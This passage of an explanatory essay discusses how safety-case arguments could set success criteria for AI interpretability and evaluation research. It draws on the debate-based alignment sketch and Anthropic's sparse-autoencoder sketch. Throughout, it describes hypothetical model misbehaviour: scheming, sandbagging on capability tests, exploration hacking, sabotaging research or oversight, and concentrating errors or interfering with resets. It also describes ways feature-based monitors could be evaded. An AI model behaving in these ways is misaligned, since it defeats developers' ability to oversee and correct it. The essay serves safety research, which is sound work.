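# Safety Cases as a Source of Success Criteria for Interpretability and Evaluation Research

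## What is a safety case, and what is a success criterion?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice later spread to railways, offshore installations, aviation and defence. Since 2024, some academics, government researchers and AI companies have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

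Safety cases matter for research as well as for decisions about releasing a model. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside AI models, and evaluation researchers test what the models can do and tend to do. Neither group has an agreed standard for when a result is good enough to rely on, and several researchers have proposed basing that standard on the claims a safety case would need.

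### The parts of a safety case

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, which is a claim about an outcome. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) contrasts safety cases with checklists of good practice and collections of relevant facts. A developer can follow every recommended procedure and still build an unsafe system, so a safety case has to explain why the facts show that the system is safe enough. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

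A safety case has a broad claim at the top, for instance that a reactor is safe to operate. Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the writers break it into subclaims, and those into narrower ones, until each is specific enough to check against evidence. *Safety cases* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for British nuclear inspectors, gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. The evidence for such a claim might be engineering calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the writers have to state its assumptions and limits.

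Some subclaims are quantitative. For example, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of operation for core damage, an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling and its fuel is severely damaged. To support such a claim, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the results. The benchmark is not a legal limit, though it is often mistaken for one. According to Hossein Nourbakhsh in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commissioners endorsed it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" but told their staff not to impose it as a requirement, because the risk calculations behind it were too uncertain.

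*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies the same structure to an AI model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two kinds of step turn this claim into something testable. The first, decomposition, is to list the ways the model could do damage, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and argue that each risk is acceptable. This works only if the list is complete, so the safety case must also claim that it is. The second, substitution, is to replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model did not score above a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks", on the assumption that the tasks and test conditions resemble real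 life.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. In the cyber example, this would be a report that the model had found a serious flaw in real software. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a bug in the test software that marked correct answers as wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows, even if the score is accurate. For example, real software may be nothing like the test tasks. Writers record defeaters in the safety case so that reviewers can see which doubts have an answer and which remain open.

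### Sketches, templates and full cases

Most of the AI literature on safety cases presents sketches or templates rather than full cases. A sketch outlines the argument for a hypothetical model, with much of the evidence imagined. A template is a more general argument that a developer could fill in for a particular system. A full case concerns a real system and relies on evidence already gathered.

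Sketches have to include guesses to be useful. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), which sets out the plans of the AI Security Institute, a British government body, for this research, argues for going into detail even where the details are guesses, because readers can find holes in a concrete argument more easily than in a vague one. The detail also means that a sketch applies less widely than a template. Full safety cases were not yet possible when Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* for the same institute. They reported that researchers did not yet know how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. A requirement drawn from a sketch therefore depends on the sketch's guesses about which evidence will exist and how much it will prove. Specialists from older safety industries have further objections to how AI researchers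 use safety cases, including that the researchers concentrate on the moment of deployment and neglect the design decisions before it.

### Inability, control and alignment

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into categories that most later work has kept. An inability case claims that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control case claims that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop the model from causing the harm even if it tried. An alignment case, which the paper calls trustworthiness, claims that the model will not try to cause the harm even if it could. The fourth category is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers that have themselves earned trust to judge systems too complex for humans to assess.

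The differences are easiest to see with scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

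If any one factor is close to zero, so is the product. An inability case can rely on a small first factor, if the model cannot reason about its own situation well enough to scheme, or on a small last factor, if its schemes would fail even without safeguards. A control case also relies on making the last factor small, and an alignment case relies on a small middle factor. Balesni and colleagues do not recommend putting numbers in, since current estimates would very likely be badly calibrated. They also thought the science behind the middle factor was too immature in 2024 to base a safety case on, and gave alignment only a supporting role.

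Inability arguments came first for practical reasons. Goemans and colleagues chose one for their template because it is the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers already relied on such arguments, often without spelling them out. Companies also routinely tested new models for dangerous capabilities, so the evidence was available. The conclusion was plausible too. The AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Finally, an inability case doesn't need a theory of the model's goals.

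The weakness of arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous is that developers are working hard to make models more capable. Once the model can do it, better testing cannot rescue the argument. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), control later faces a similar problem, because it also needs the model's capabilities to stay below some threshold.

The tests may also become less trustworthy before that point. A sufficiently capable model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a capability test. Balesni and colleagues describe a model with very dangerous hacking skills that fails cyber tests on purpose and receives a "medium risk" rating. Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks a skill or is hiding it.

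Some recent work has already moved away from inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case that builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind and relies mainly on control and other safeguards. The accompanying review finds many defeaters that would have been fatal to a case based on inability alone, and finds strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether.

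That makes safety cases depend more on the claim that a capable model will not try to cause harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) produced the first detailed sketch of an alignment case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, but did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from it.

### Evaluations and interpretability

An evaluation is a test of a model's behaviour. Capability evaluations measure the best a model can do at a task, so testers often train or prompt the model to bring out its full ability. Other evaluations test what a model chooses to do, for example by giving it an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. This is a problem for an alignment case, because a scheming model that suspects a test may behave identically to a well-intentioned one.

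This is the main reason for interest in interpretability, which studies a model's internal computation to explain or predict what it does. If the two models differ inside, a tool that reads their internal activity might tell them apart. For example, Balesni and colleagues imagine a method that detects whether a model is trying to work out if a tempting opportunity is real or staged. Buhl, Sett and colleagues expected in 2024 that safety cases for advanced systems would increasingly need a mechanistic understanding of the model, and noted that even developers lacked one.

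A few terms recur in this research. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction or pattern in that activity that seems to stand for a concept, such as a city, a programming error or a lie. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it to rebuild the original numbers as accurately as possible from those few features, then try to work out what each feature means. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can check whether a detection method finds it.

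### Success criteria and the proxy problem

A success criterion states what a research result must show, and how well, to be sufficient. For example, the apprentice baseline in the cyber template specifies the test, the comparison and the score above which the claim fails. "We found features that people can interpret" is not a success criterion because it only reports a result.

The sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues gives a more abstract example. It concerns an AI research assistant that its developers train through debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges between them. Two of its claims are that the assistant's error rate in use will stay below some level ε, and that an error rate of ε is too low for the assistant to cause unacceptable harm. Research on debate would then have a definite target, which is to show that training brings the error rate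 down to ε and that continued training keeps it there. Someone still has to establish what value of ε is low enough, which depends on where the assistant works and how much damage a few bad answers could do.

Criteria of this sort are useful only to the extent that what researchers measure tracks the safety property they care about. The proxy problem is that it may not, and this problem can arise at every substitution step in a safety case.

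Nuclear safety also relies on proxies. The NRC's core damage figure is a proxy for goals about deaths from accidents and from cancer among people living near a plant. Nuclear engineers can check a proxy against the goal behind it because they have models that link core damage to the release of radioactivity, and that release to the doses people receive. For several years NRC staff tried to define a "large release" of radioactivity, to go with a guideline of no more than one such release per million years of reactor operation. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent, and they dropped the effort. The health goals themselves leave out contaminated land, which the staff recognised after Chernobyl as a potentially major cost to society.

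AI researchers have no comparable chain of models, so Goemans and colleagues declined to attach a numerical risk threshold to their template. Linking test scores to a probability of harm would have suggested a rigour that did not exist.

The usual proxy for SAEs is reconstruction, or how closely the SAE rebuilds the model's original activity. Suppose a model has an internal direction that becomes active only when the model is deceiving its user, which happens on one word in 100,000, and that this direction accounts for a tenth of the variation in the activity on those words. An SAE that lacks this feature does a tenth worse on those words and no worse elsewhere, so the average loss over all text is about one part in a million. Researchers might report that 95% of the variation was recovered whether or not the SAE had the deception feature, so citing that figure in a safety case wouldn't show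 whether the SAE had captured the one feature that mattered. A poor reconstruction score does show that the SAE has lost something, but a good score doesn't show whether the small remainder matters. Finding a feature labelled "deception" isn't enough either, since it may respond to stories about liars but not activate when the model itself lies.

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, helps explain how a measure like this can guide a subfield for years. Kuhn argued that most scientists spend their time solving puzzles, meaning problems with an assured solution and rules for recognising one. He added that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer, are often not puzzles, and that a research community can become insulated from important problems it cannot put in that form. Getting an SAE to rebuild activity more accurately with fewer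 features is a good puzzle because anyone can compute the score and each improvement is real. Showing that a model is safe is not yet a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because the field has no agreed measure of progress towards it. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay calling for more basic science in AI safety, compares the situation to estimating a reactor's risk without knowing nuclear physics. SAE researchers could therefore improve their scores every year without the field agreeing on whether anyone was closer to showing that a model is safe.

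## Who proposes that safety cases should set research targets, and how would it work?

The proposal that safety cases should guide research can mean three things. The weakest version is that writing a safety case helps researchers choose topics, because the writers find out what evidence they lack. A stronger version is that a safety case also defines how much of that evidence is enough. The strongest version makes safety cases the only standard, so research that fills no gap in a safety case does not count as progress.

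Support for the modest version is only weak support for the others. The writers of a safety case might discover that they can't detect sandbagging, for example, but still not know how reliable a detector would have to be. All the main proposers think safety cases help researchers choose topics. The alignment team at the AI Security Institute comes closest to saying that safety cases can also define what results would be enough. None argues that safety cases should be the only standard.

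### From mapping problems to sharing them out

Geoffrey Irving made a modest case for using safety cases to set research targets in the AI Security Institute's 2024 plans for safety case research. Irving wanted the institute to use the guesses in a safety case sketch to identify where research was most needed, well before more advanced models arrived. One example was red teams, which try to break a safety measure. Their failure is good evidence for the measure only if they were skilled and well motivated, so someone has to work out how to show that they were. Irving called safety cases an "important (but not the only)" part of a developer's approach to safety.

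A year later the alignment team at the institute (UK AISI) turned this into a research programme. In its agenda, published in May 2025, the team argues that alignment researchers have a coordination problem, because the value of one piece of work depends on what other people are doing. For example, a proof that a training method produces honest models is of little use if nobody can run the method at a reasonable cost. Researchers can't easily see these connections, so they tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to run experiments on, and neglect others that matter more.

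The team's remedy is to write a safety case sketch for a proposed alignment method, leaving holes where evidence is missing. It then restates each hole as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, and pays specialists in that field who have never worked on alignment to solve it. The team thought that a mathematician could work on most of the problems it had found without understanding the rest of the safety case, and that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without anyone having to find new problems.

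Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the same programme, describes the procedure from the top down. The researchers start with a headline claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems. They divide it into smaller and smaller subclaims until they reach "crisp theoretical statements or clean evaluations" that many groups can attempt at once. They want to prove that a training method yields a safe model if training reaches its optimum, and then to gather experimental evidence that training has reached it. They call such a proof an asymptotic guarantee. Pfau presents this approach as a middle way between testing a model on datasets, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that the model always meets a specification, which looks too hard.

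If the method in the sketch turns out not to work, the research it inspired could be wasted. Pfau hopes the subproblems would remain useful, since a different training method would also need evidence that training had reached its optimum. A commenter on the UK AISI agenda did not expect debate to work but thought many of its subproblems were useful anyway.

The team says the sketch clarifies exactly what needs solving and which assumptions a researcher may make, though the team doesn't claim to have discovered the problems on its list. This clarity helps with more than choosing topics, because a researcher who knows what the rest of the safety case will supply also knows what their own result has to add.

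Other teams at the institute use safety case sketches to decide which evaluations to build. According to UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the team studying autonomous systems uses them to look for abilities that would let a model defeat a safeguard, then writes tests for those abilities. The control team sketched a safety case for an AI agent that might leak sensitive information. It relies on three claims, none of which the red team's success rate alone would support: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work as well in use as in the test, and that developers extrapolate cautiously from the results.

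### The debate sketch

The fullest example of the procedure is the alignment case by Buhl and colleagues for an AI research assistant trained through debate. Its top-level claim is that the assistant will not cause unacceptable outcomes when an AI company uses it for internal research. The assistant is slightly better than humans at this work and runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The danger the sketch examines in detail is sabotage, such as a paper containing faked data.

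Four claims have to hold:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game close to optimally, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate does not drift past a slightly higher figure, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low for the model to cause unacceptable outcomes.

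The first claim assumes that the model tried its best strategies during training. Training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, so a model could protect its existing behaviour by never trying the strategies that would change it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might avoid a strong counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues wanted an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model has not passed up substantial reward. They did not know how to get one, and strongly expected to need new methods for looking inside the model.

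This gives interpretability researchers a specific problem, which UK AISI calls eliciting bad contexts. The model behaves well on ordinary inputs, and the task is to find any inputs on which it would behave badly. The institute points out that this is a much smaller job than explaining the whole network.

It is less clear how researchers would recognise a solution. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, it was probably already playing near its best. But the opponent could be holding back too, since both debaters are versions of the system under suspicion. Another approach is to deliberately train model organisms to exploration hack and check whether a detection method catches them. The sketch gives no figure for how much reward a model may forgo or how many of these model organisms a method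 must catch, so researchers have no threshold for success.

The second claim, that good debaters give mostly correct answers, is hard to test because humans cannot check most of the model's answers directly, which is why the developers use debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge assess every line. M would be infeasible to run, but a debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments. If both sides play well, the outcome on that path should match the outcome of the whole tree, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better. Supporting the second claim then requires showing that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true.

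Debate can fail to match M because of obfuscated arguments, a problem found in experiments with people. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. As Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in summer 2026, a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say there was probably a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. M would find the mistake by checking every step, but a debate that follows one path might miss it.

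Here Buhl and colleagues set a definite success criterion, requiring proofs that the debate rules give nearly the same answers as M and that the method works for debaters with realistic computing limits. They had in mind new rules, called prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. They believed that these rules avoid obfuscated arguments as long as small changes in those probabilities do not change the final answer, a condition known as stability. They did not know how to support the stability claim and left the space for its evidence blank. The method gives no answer on unstable questions, so a lack of stability would make the model less useful rather than more dangerous.

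More than a year after the sketch appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments and could not yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that this general kind of oversight works. Requiring a proof does make it easy to tell that the criterion has not been met.

The other half of the second claim, that M's answers are mostly true, depends on the human judges. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but if the judges share a bias, the model would learn to exploit it. Researchers can measure such biases in mathematics, where they know the right answers, though the results may not carry over to questions whose answers they don't know. Buhl and colleagues' list of open challenges also includes determining how low systematic error must be.

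UK AISI has since made part of this problem more precise. In a reply to comments on the agenda, it describes assuming that judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. Researchers would then look for debate rules that detect when these errors could reverse the result, and that report uncertainty in those cases. This problem is specific enough that a theorist might solve it, unlike the general complaint that human judges are biased. It still requires a large assumption about people, since someone has to choose the fraction.

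Even with unbiased judges, M would not be reliable on every question. Some truths may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. A false conclusion might also survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of the argument, which prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent.

The third and fourth claims are about the model in use. Developers would keep the error rate down by continuing to judge the model's actions through debate and regularly retraining it. To show that the remaining errors are tolerable, they would estimate Z, the number of harmful actions it takes to sabotage a piece of research, and compare it with the number of errors they expect.

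Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions in a run and needs 50 harmful ones to get a false result past the checks. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it would make 10 errors on average. If the errors occur independently, the chance of 50 in one run is negligible.

However, a scheming model's errors would not be independent, and the agenda acknowledges that in the worst case the model could choose where to make them. Over 100 runs, the same average rate allows 1,000 errors, enough to sabotage 20 runs if the model concentrated them. Regular retraining and resetting the datacentre are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues accept that the model might interfere with the reset or coordinate across runs without communicating. A low average error rate would therefore satisfy the fourth claim only if there were also evidence that the errors do not cluster.

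Buhl and colleagues think a few bad actions by the most dangerous superhuman systems probably could cause great harm. The fourth claim then fails by definition, and the third fails too, because retraining would come too late. A research group could meet every target in the sketch and still be unable to support a safety case for those systems.

### Basic research with a use in mind

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* focuses less on particular gaps than on the kind of science that could fill them. It raises the concern that companies and governments mostly fund quick, practical work, which won't add up to a safety case for a powerful model. The essay draws on Donald Stokes's 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, which argued that basic and applied science need not compete. Louis Pasteur wanted both to understand microorganisms and to solve public health problems, and the same research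 did both. The essay proposes use-inspired basic research of this kind, with a future safety case as the intended use.

The essay also explains how researchers with little in common might work together. Sociologists of science use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups share but understand differently. In the essay's example, physicists and radio engineers developed radio transmitters during the Second World War. The physicists saw an application of electrodynamics, the engineers saw a problem about inputs and outputs, and each group picked up methods from the other. A safety case could similarly serve basic researchers as a list of gaps in their knowledge, applied researchers as a specification for evaluations, and policymakers as a source of standards to write into law.

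The comparison is weaker than it looks because the physicists and engineers had a device they could switch on to see whether it worked. The essay concedes that robust safety cases for advanced AI are hypothetical, and it leaves it to future work to detail the ones that should inspire research. Its historical examples (Maxwell, Shannon and Pasteur) are famous successes picked with hindsight, so they show that deep science can come from a practical aim, but not how often it does.

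The essay therefore supports only the modest version of the proposal. It describes safety cases as an inspiration for research rather than a precise recipe, and it leaves basic researchers free to explore new areas. It also describes a plan to identify more specific gaps by building on Irving's sketches, which would bring its approach closer to the institute's procedure. Anthropic has also said that it wants its own sketches to guide its research.

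The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats safety cases as a way to combine evidence from many kinds of assessment. It says that interpretability could contribute "if thorough enough" but doesn't specify how thorough. Its standard for current interpretability research is instead to find flaws in a model better than black-box methods, which examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

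Researchers can apply this standard now, but it is relative. If black-box tests found 20% of a model's hidden flaws and an interpretability tool found 30%, the tool would meet the standard but still fall far short of the 99% that a safety case might need.

### Grants and a new organisation

The institute has since carried out the recruiting part of its plan through the Alignment Project, an international grant fund it launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and that the fund had grown to £27 million. The successful projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

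At least one of the grants is relevant to a gap in the debate sketch. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict which solution training will settle on. The first claim in the sketch needs this kind of evidence, because good debating strategies don't help if training settles on a different solution. The announcement describes only what the grantees plan to do, so it doesn't yet show whether outside specialists can close the gaps.

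The institute did not make safety cases a condition of funding. It assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the fund's problems by academic discipline and welcomes projects that address its broad goals without tackling a listed problem. It also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The institute has therefore used safety case sketches as one of several sources of topics.

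Irving, Pfau and other members of the alignment team have helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to pursue many theoretical approaches to alignment in parallel. Its initial funding is a $160 million grant, described in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The founders do not mention safety cases in their launch announcement, but they have kept several problems from the debate sketch. For example, they still want asymptotic guarantees and ask whether practical training can reach the strategies that would make debate safe.

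Their standard for a solution has changed somewhat. Resolution aims to prove its guarantees under certain assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. That may be the most anyone can do soon, but it would not complete the debate sketch, which needs the error rate to hold for the actual model in use.

Irving described success to 80,000 Hours in similarly practical terms. Researchers would identify an obstacle to one of the AI companies' training methods and show, by proof or small experiment, that one algorithm fails on it and another succeeds. They would then advise the companies to scale up the one that works. A company could follow that advice and get a safer model without knowing whether the model's error rate was low enough.

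## What does Anthropic's interpretability sketch require researchers to show?

Buhl and colleagues expected to need new methods for looking inside a model but did not say what they would be. A sketch that Roger Grosse published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2024 starts with the sparse autoencoder as its tool and describes the experiments that would have to succeed before a developer could rely on it. It is the most detailed public safety case sketch based on interpretability.

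The sketch is the first of the *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. The second is a control case, and the third is based on what a model's training rewards. Anthropic presents all three as hypothetical examples rather than company policy, and the specific claims in them as Grosse's own opinions. Grosse deliberately imagined that the experiments in the sketches would go well.

### The hypothetical model

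At the time, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and attached precautions to each. The company had not yet defined ASL-4, but expected it to cover models that could become the main source of a national security risk such as biological weapons, survive and copy themselves without human help, or do AI research on their own.

In the sketch, a developer wants to deploy a model at this level. Tests cannot rule out that the model is able to cause a catastrophe, so the developer can no longer make an inability case. The tests also cannot rule out that the model is able to sabotage the developer's safety work, which is a harder problem because the model might be able to spoil the tests themselves.

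Grosse takes three sabotage threats from earlier work by Benton and colleagues:

- **Sabotaging an organisation (T1).** People use the model widely at work, and it brings about a bad outcome over many separate interactions. It might add subtle weaknesses to software or write misleading summaries of experiments. The developer has to show that the overall risk from such incidents is very low.
- **Hiding behaviour until deployment (T2).** The model recognises tests and responds strategically, either by sandbagging or by appearing better-intentioned than it is. The developer has to show that the model's abilities and motives in testing match those in use.
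- **Undermining oversight (T3).** The developer uses the model to help check AI systems, for example by grading tests, and it skews the results so that the developer deploys an unsafe model. The developer has to show that the model will not do this.

### Claims and safeguards

The argument has two main claims, each with a subclaim that experiments have to support:

- **C1.1:** The model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering an alarm based on its features, followed by a detailed analysis of the session.
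- **C1.1.1:** The method for finding features is good enough to detect, with high probability, any concerning reasoning that happens consistently enough to cause a bad outcome.
- **C1.2:** The model cannot adjust its apparent abilities, motives or behaviour to whether it is in a test without the developer catching it.
- **C1.2.1:** If changing the model's belief about whether it is in a test makes no difference to an evaluation, the model is not adjusting its behaviour on that evaluation.

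A commenter on the sketches asked why the second main claim matters, since the alarm runs during deployment and should catch the model if it misbehaves. One answer is that developers use capability tests to choose their precautions. A model that sandbagged on those tests could be rated ASL-4 when its real abilities required stronger protection against theft, and the alarm would not help once someone had stolen the model.

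To build the alarm, the developers train SAEs on every layer of the model. They list concepts relevant to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. To find matching features, they have a weaker AI model label all the features, then select those whose labels match the list. They also instruct or perturb the main model to misbehave and note which features become active.

The labelling model must be too weak to carry out sabotage itself, or the developers would need a second safety case for it. Grosse warns that the subtlest features might make sense only to a model strong enough to be dangerous.

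People then examine the candidate features and sort them into two groups. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, are often harmless if they appear once but worrying if they keep appearing. The developers point these out to the user and, with permission, save the conversation for study. Features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never activate in harmless use. If one does, the system ends the session and researchers investigate. If this happens more than a few times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

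The same commenter pointed out that after an alarm, researchers must also recognise dangerous behaviour when they read the flagged session, and do so early enough to stop the harm. None of the sketch's four validations tests these steps separately. Privacy agreements would also keep researchers from reading some customers' conversations, though Grosse notes that organisational sabotage and undermined oversight are mainly risks inside the company, where that obstacle is smaller.

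The developers also promise never to use the features in training. If they penalised the model whenever a deception feature became active, it might learn to deceive without activating the feature. Grosse considers it implausible that a model at this level could learn to suppress its own features without such a training signal. According to a note in the original sketch, a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and Anthropic had no clear picture of how to do so. Another commenter proposed measuring whether models can control their own features when asked, and whether larger models are better at it.

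None of this requires the features to be the true units of the model's computation. Grosse doesn't claim that they are, because that would be hard to demonstrate. Grosse adds that a different detector, such as a classifier trained on examples of deception, could support a similar argument. The sketch's success criteria therefore concern what the detector catches, and none of them uses reconstruction scores.

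### Detecting harmful plans

The first validation, V1.1, tests the alarm on three model organisms, chosen to represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. Grosse offers two versions of the test. If features keep their meaning through the later stages of training, the developers can learn them once, from the model before those stages, and check that the features expose all three model organisms. Otherwise, the developers have to repeat the entire search on each model organism, without using any information about how it was trained.

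In the imagined results, some features of concern activate every time a model organism defects, meaning that it acts on its bad intentions. These features stay inactive in situations the developers believe to be harmless. Switching them off prevents the harmful behaviour, which suggests that they help cause it.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that the features stay inactive in harmless use. A feature for intending harm would probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Grosse accepts that there may be no set of features that stays inactive in ordinary use and is still sufficient to detect real plots.

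The rule about a handful of alarms makes this requirement stricter than it sounds. If the model handled 10 million conversations a day and the developers would tolerate five alarms a month, the detector could raise at most one false alarm per 60 million conversations. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but make it more likely to miss a real plot.

In response to the sketch, the researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill noted that such features would also be difficult to find. An SAE generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data, and the features of high concern are supposed to be almost absent from normal use. The developers would have to look for them in other data, such as transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. They could also instruct the model to behave badly, but a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic.

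Features of moderate concern are easier to find. A model may lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman, and a deception feature learned from that role might also activate when the model vouches for code it has secretly sabotaged. Goldowsky-Dill pointed out that all these approaches rely on features transferring from the setting where researchers found them to the model's own behaviour in deployment. He thought researchers could collect enough evidence to consider this transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it.

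The reply to Goldowsky-Dill, apparently from Grosse, agreed that this was an open problem and suggested raising the alarm only when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for a fictional character's thoughts are not. That might prevent false alarms about Voldemort, but the detector would then miss a real plot that happened to activate the fiction features.

The causal test has a different weakness. C1.1 requires every route to sabotage to pass through the known features, but switching those features off shows only that these model organisms depended on them. Other routes to sabotage could still exist. One commenter made this objection and expected the evidence to weaken as models become more capable and find more ways to cause harm.

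A reply roughly estimated how much the test could show. If researchers found, without much tuning on the test cases, a feature that was necessary for every defection in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, its writer would be at least 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. That would cut the risk about fivefold. The estimate is one person's judgement, and the same person thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature. It also assumes a diverse set of model organisms, whereas the sketch has three, and three successes are weak statistical evidence about a fourth model.

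### Features the search could miss

An alarm cannot respond to a feature that the SAE never learned, so the second validation, V1.2, concerns how much data the SAE needs. The developers estimate by experiment how many training examples it takes to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context) and how many times a concept must appear before an SAE learns a feature for it. From these two numbers they work out how much of the model's original training data to run through the SAE.

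For example, suppose a backdoor takes at least 1,000 examples and an SAE needs 100 appearances to learn a feature. A random tenth of the data would contain about 100 of the examples, so the developers should use comfortably more than a tenth. But if 50 examples were enough for a backdoor, even the whole dataset could contain too few. Grosse lists among the sketch's limitations that the experiments might show that ruling out missing features is impractical.

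The reasoning also depends on deliberate backdoors being the worst case. Grosse expects a deliberate backdoor to need fewer examples than misbehaviour that arises naturally, so an SAE trained on enough data to learn the backdoor's features should also learn the features of natural misbehaviour. This is plausible for behaviour that a model picks up from text. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies to a goal that first forms in later training, when the model learns from rewards, because the original data might contain no examples of that goal to count.

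Even a complete set of features could fail during use. A model's internal representations might shift over a long task until it can plan in ways that the learned features no longer detect. Features might also be harmless individually but harmful as part of a circuit, a group of connected features that carries out some step of the computation. Grosse thinks circuits could replace features in the argument if necessary. Researchers would then have to repeat the validations for circuits.

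### Changing what the model believes about a test

C1.2 depends on steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activity to change what the model does. The developers look for "truth features", which are closely related to whether the model treats a statement as true. They then give the model two versions of the same evaluation. One opens with a statement that this is a pre-deployment test, and the other with a statement that the model is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring it. In both versions, they steer the truth features so that the model behaves as if it believed the opening statement.

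A sandbagging model should score higher when it believes the test is over. In the imagined results, the model's score is not significantly higher, and the model never misbehaves when the developers stage an opportunity. The features of concern are also about equally active in both versions.

A result like this is reassuring only if the steering worked, because a model that sandbags would also score the same both times if the steering failed to change its belief. The third validation, V1.3, therefore checks the truth features directly. The developers observe when the features activate, then manipulate them and see whether the model behaves as it would if it believed the statement. They do this in settings similar enough to the real evaluations for the results to carry over.

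Grosse doubts whether researchers can find a feature close enough to belief for this purpose. Steering might also produce internal activity so unusual that the model notices something odd or behaves abnormally. A more direct check would use a model organism trained to sandbag. If steering convinced it that the test was over, its score should rise to match its known ability. V1.3 does not include this check, but the developers could add it to the fourth validation.

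### The red-blue game

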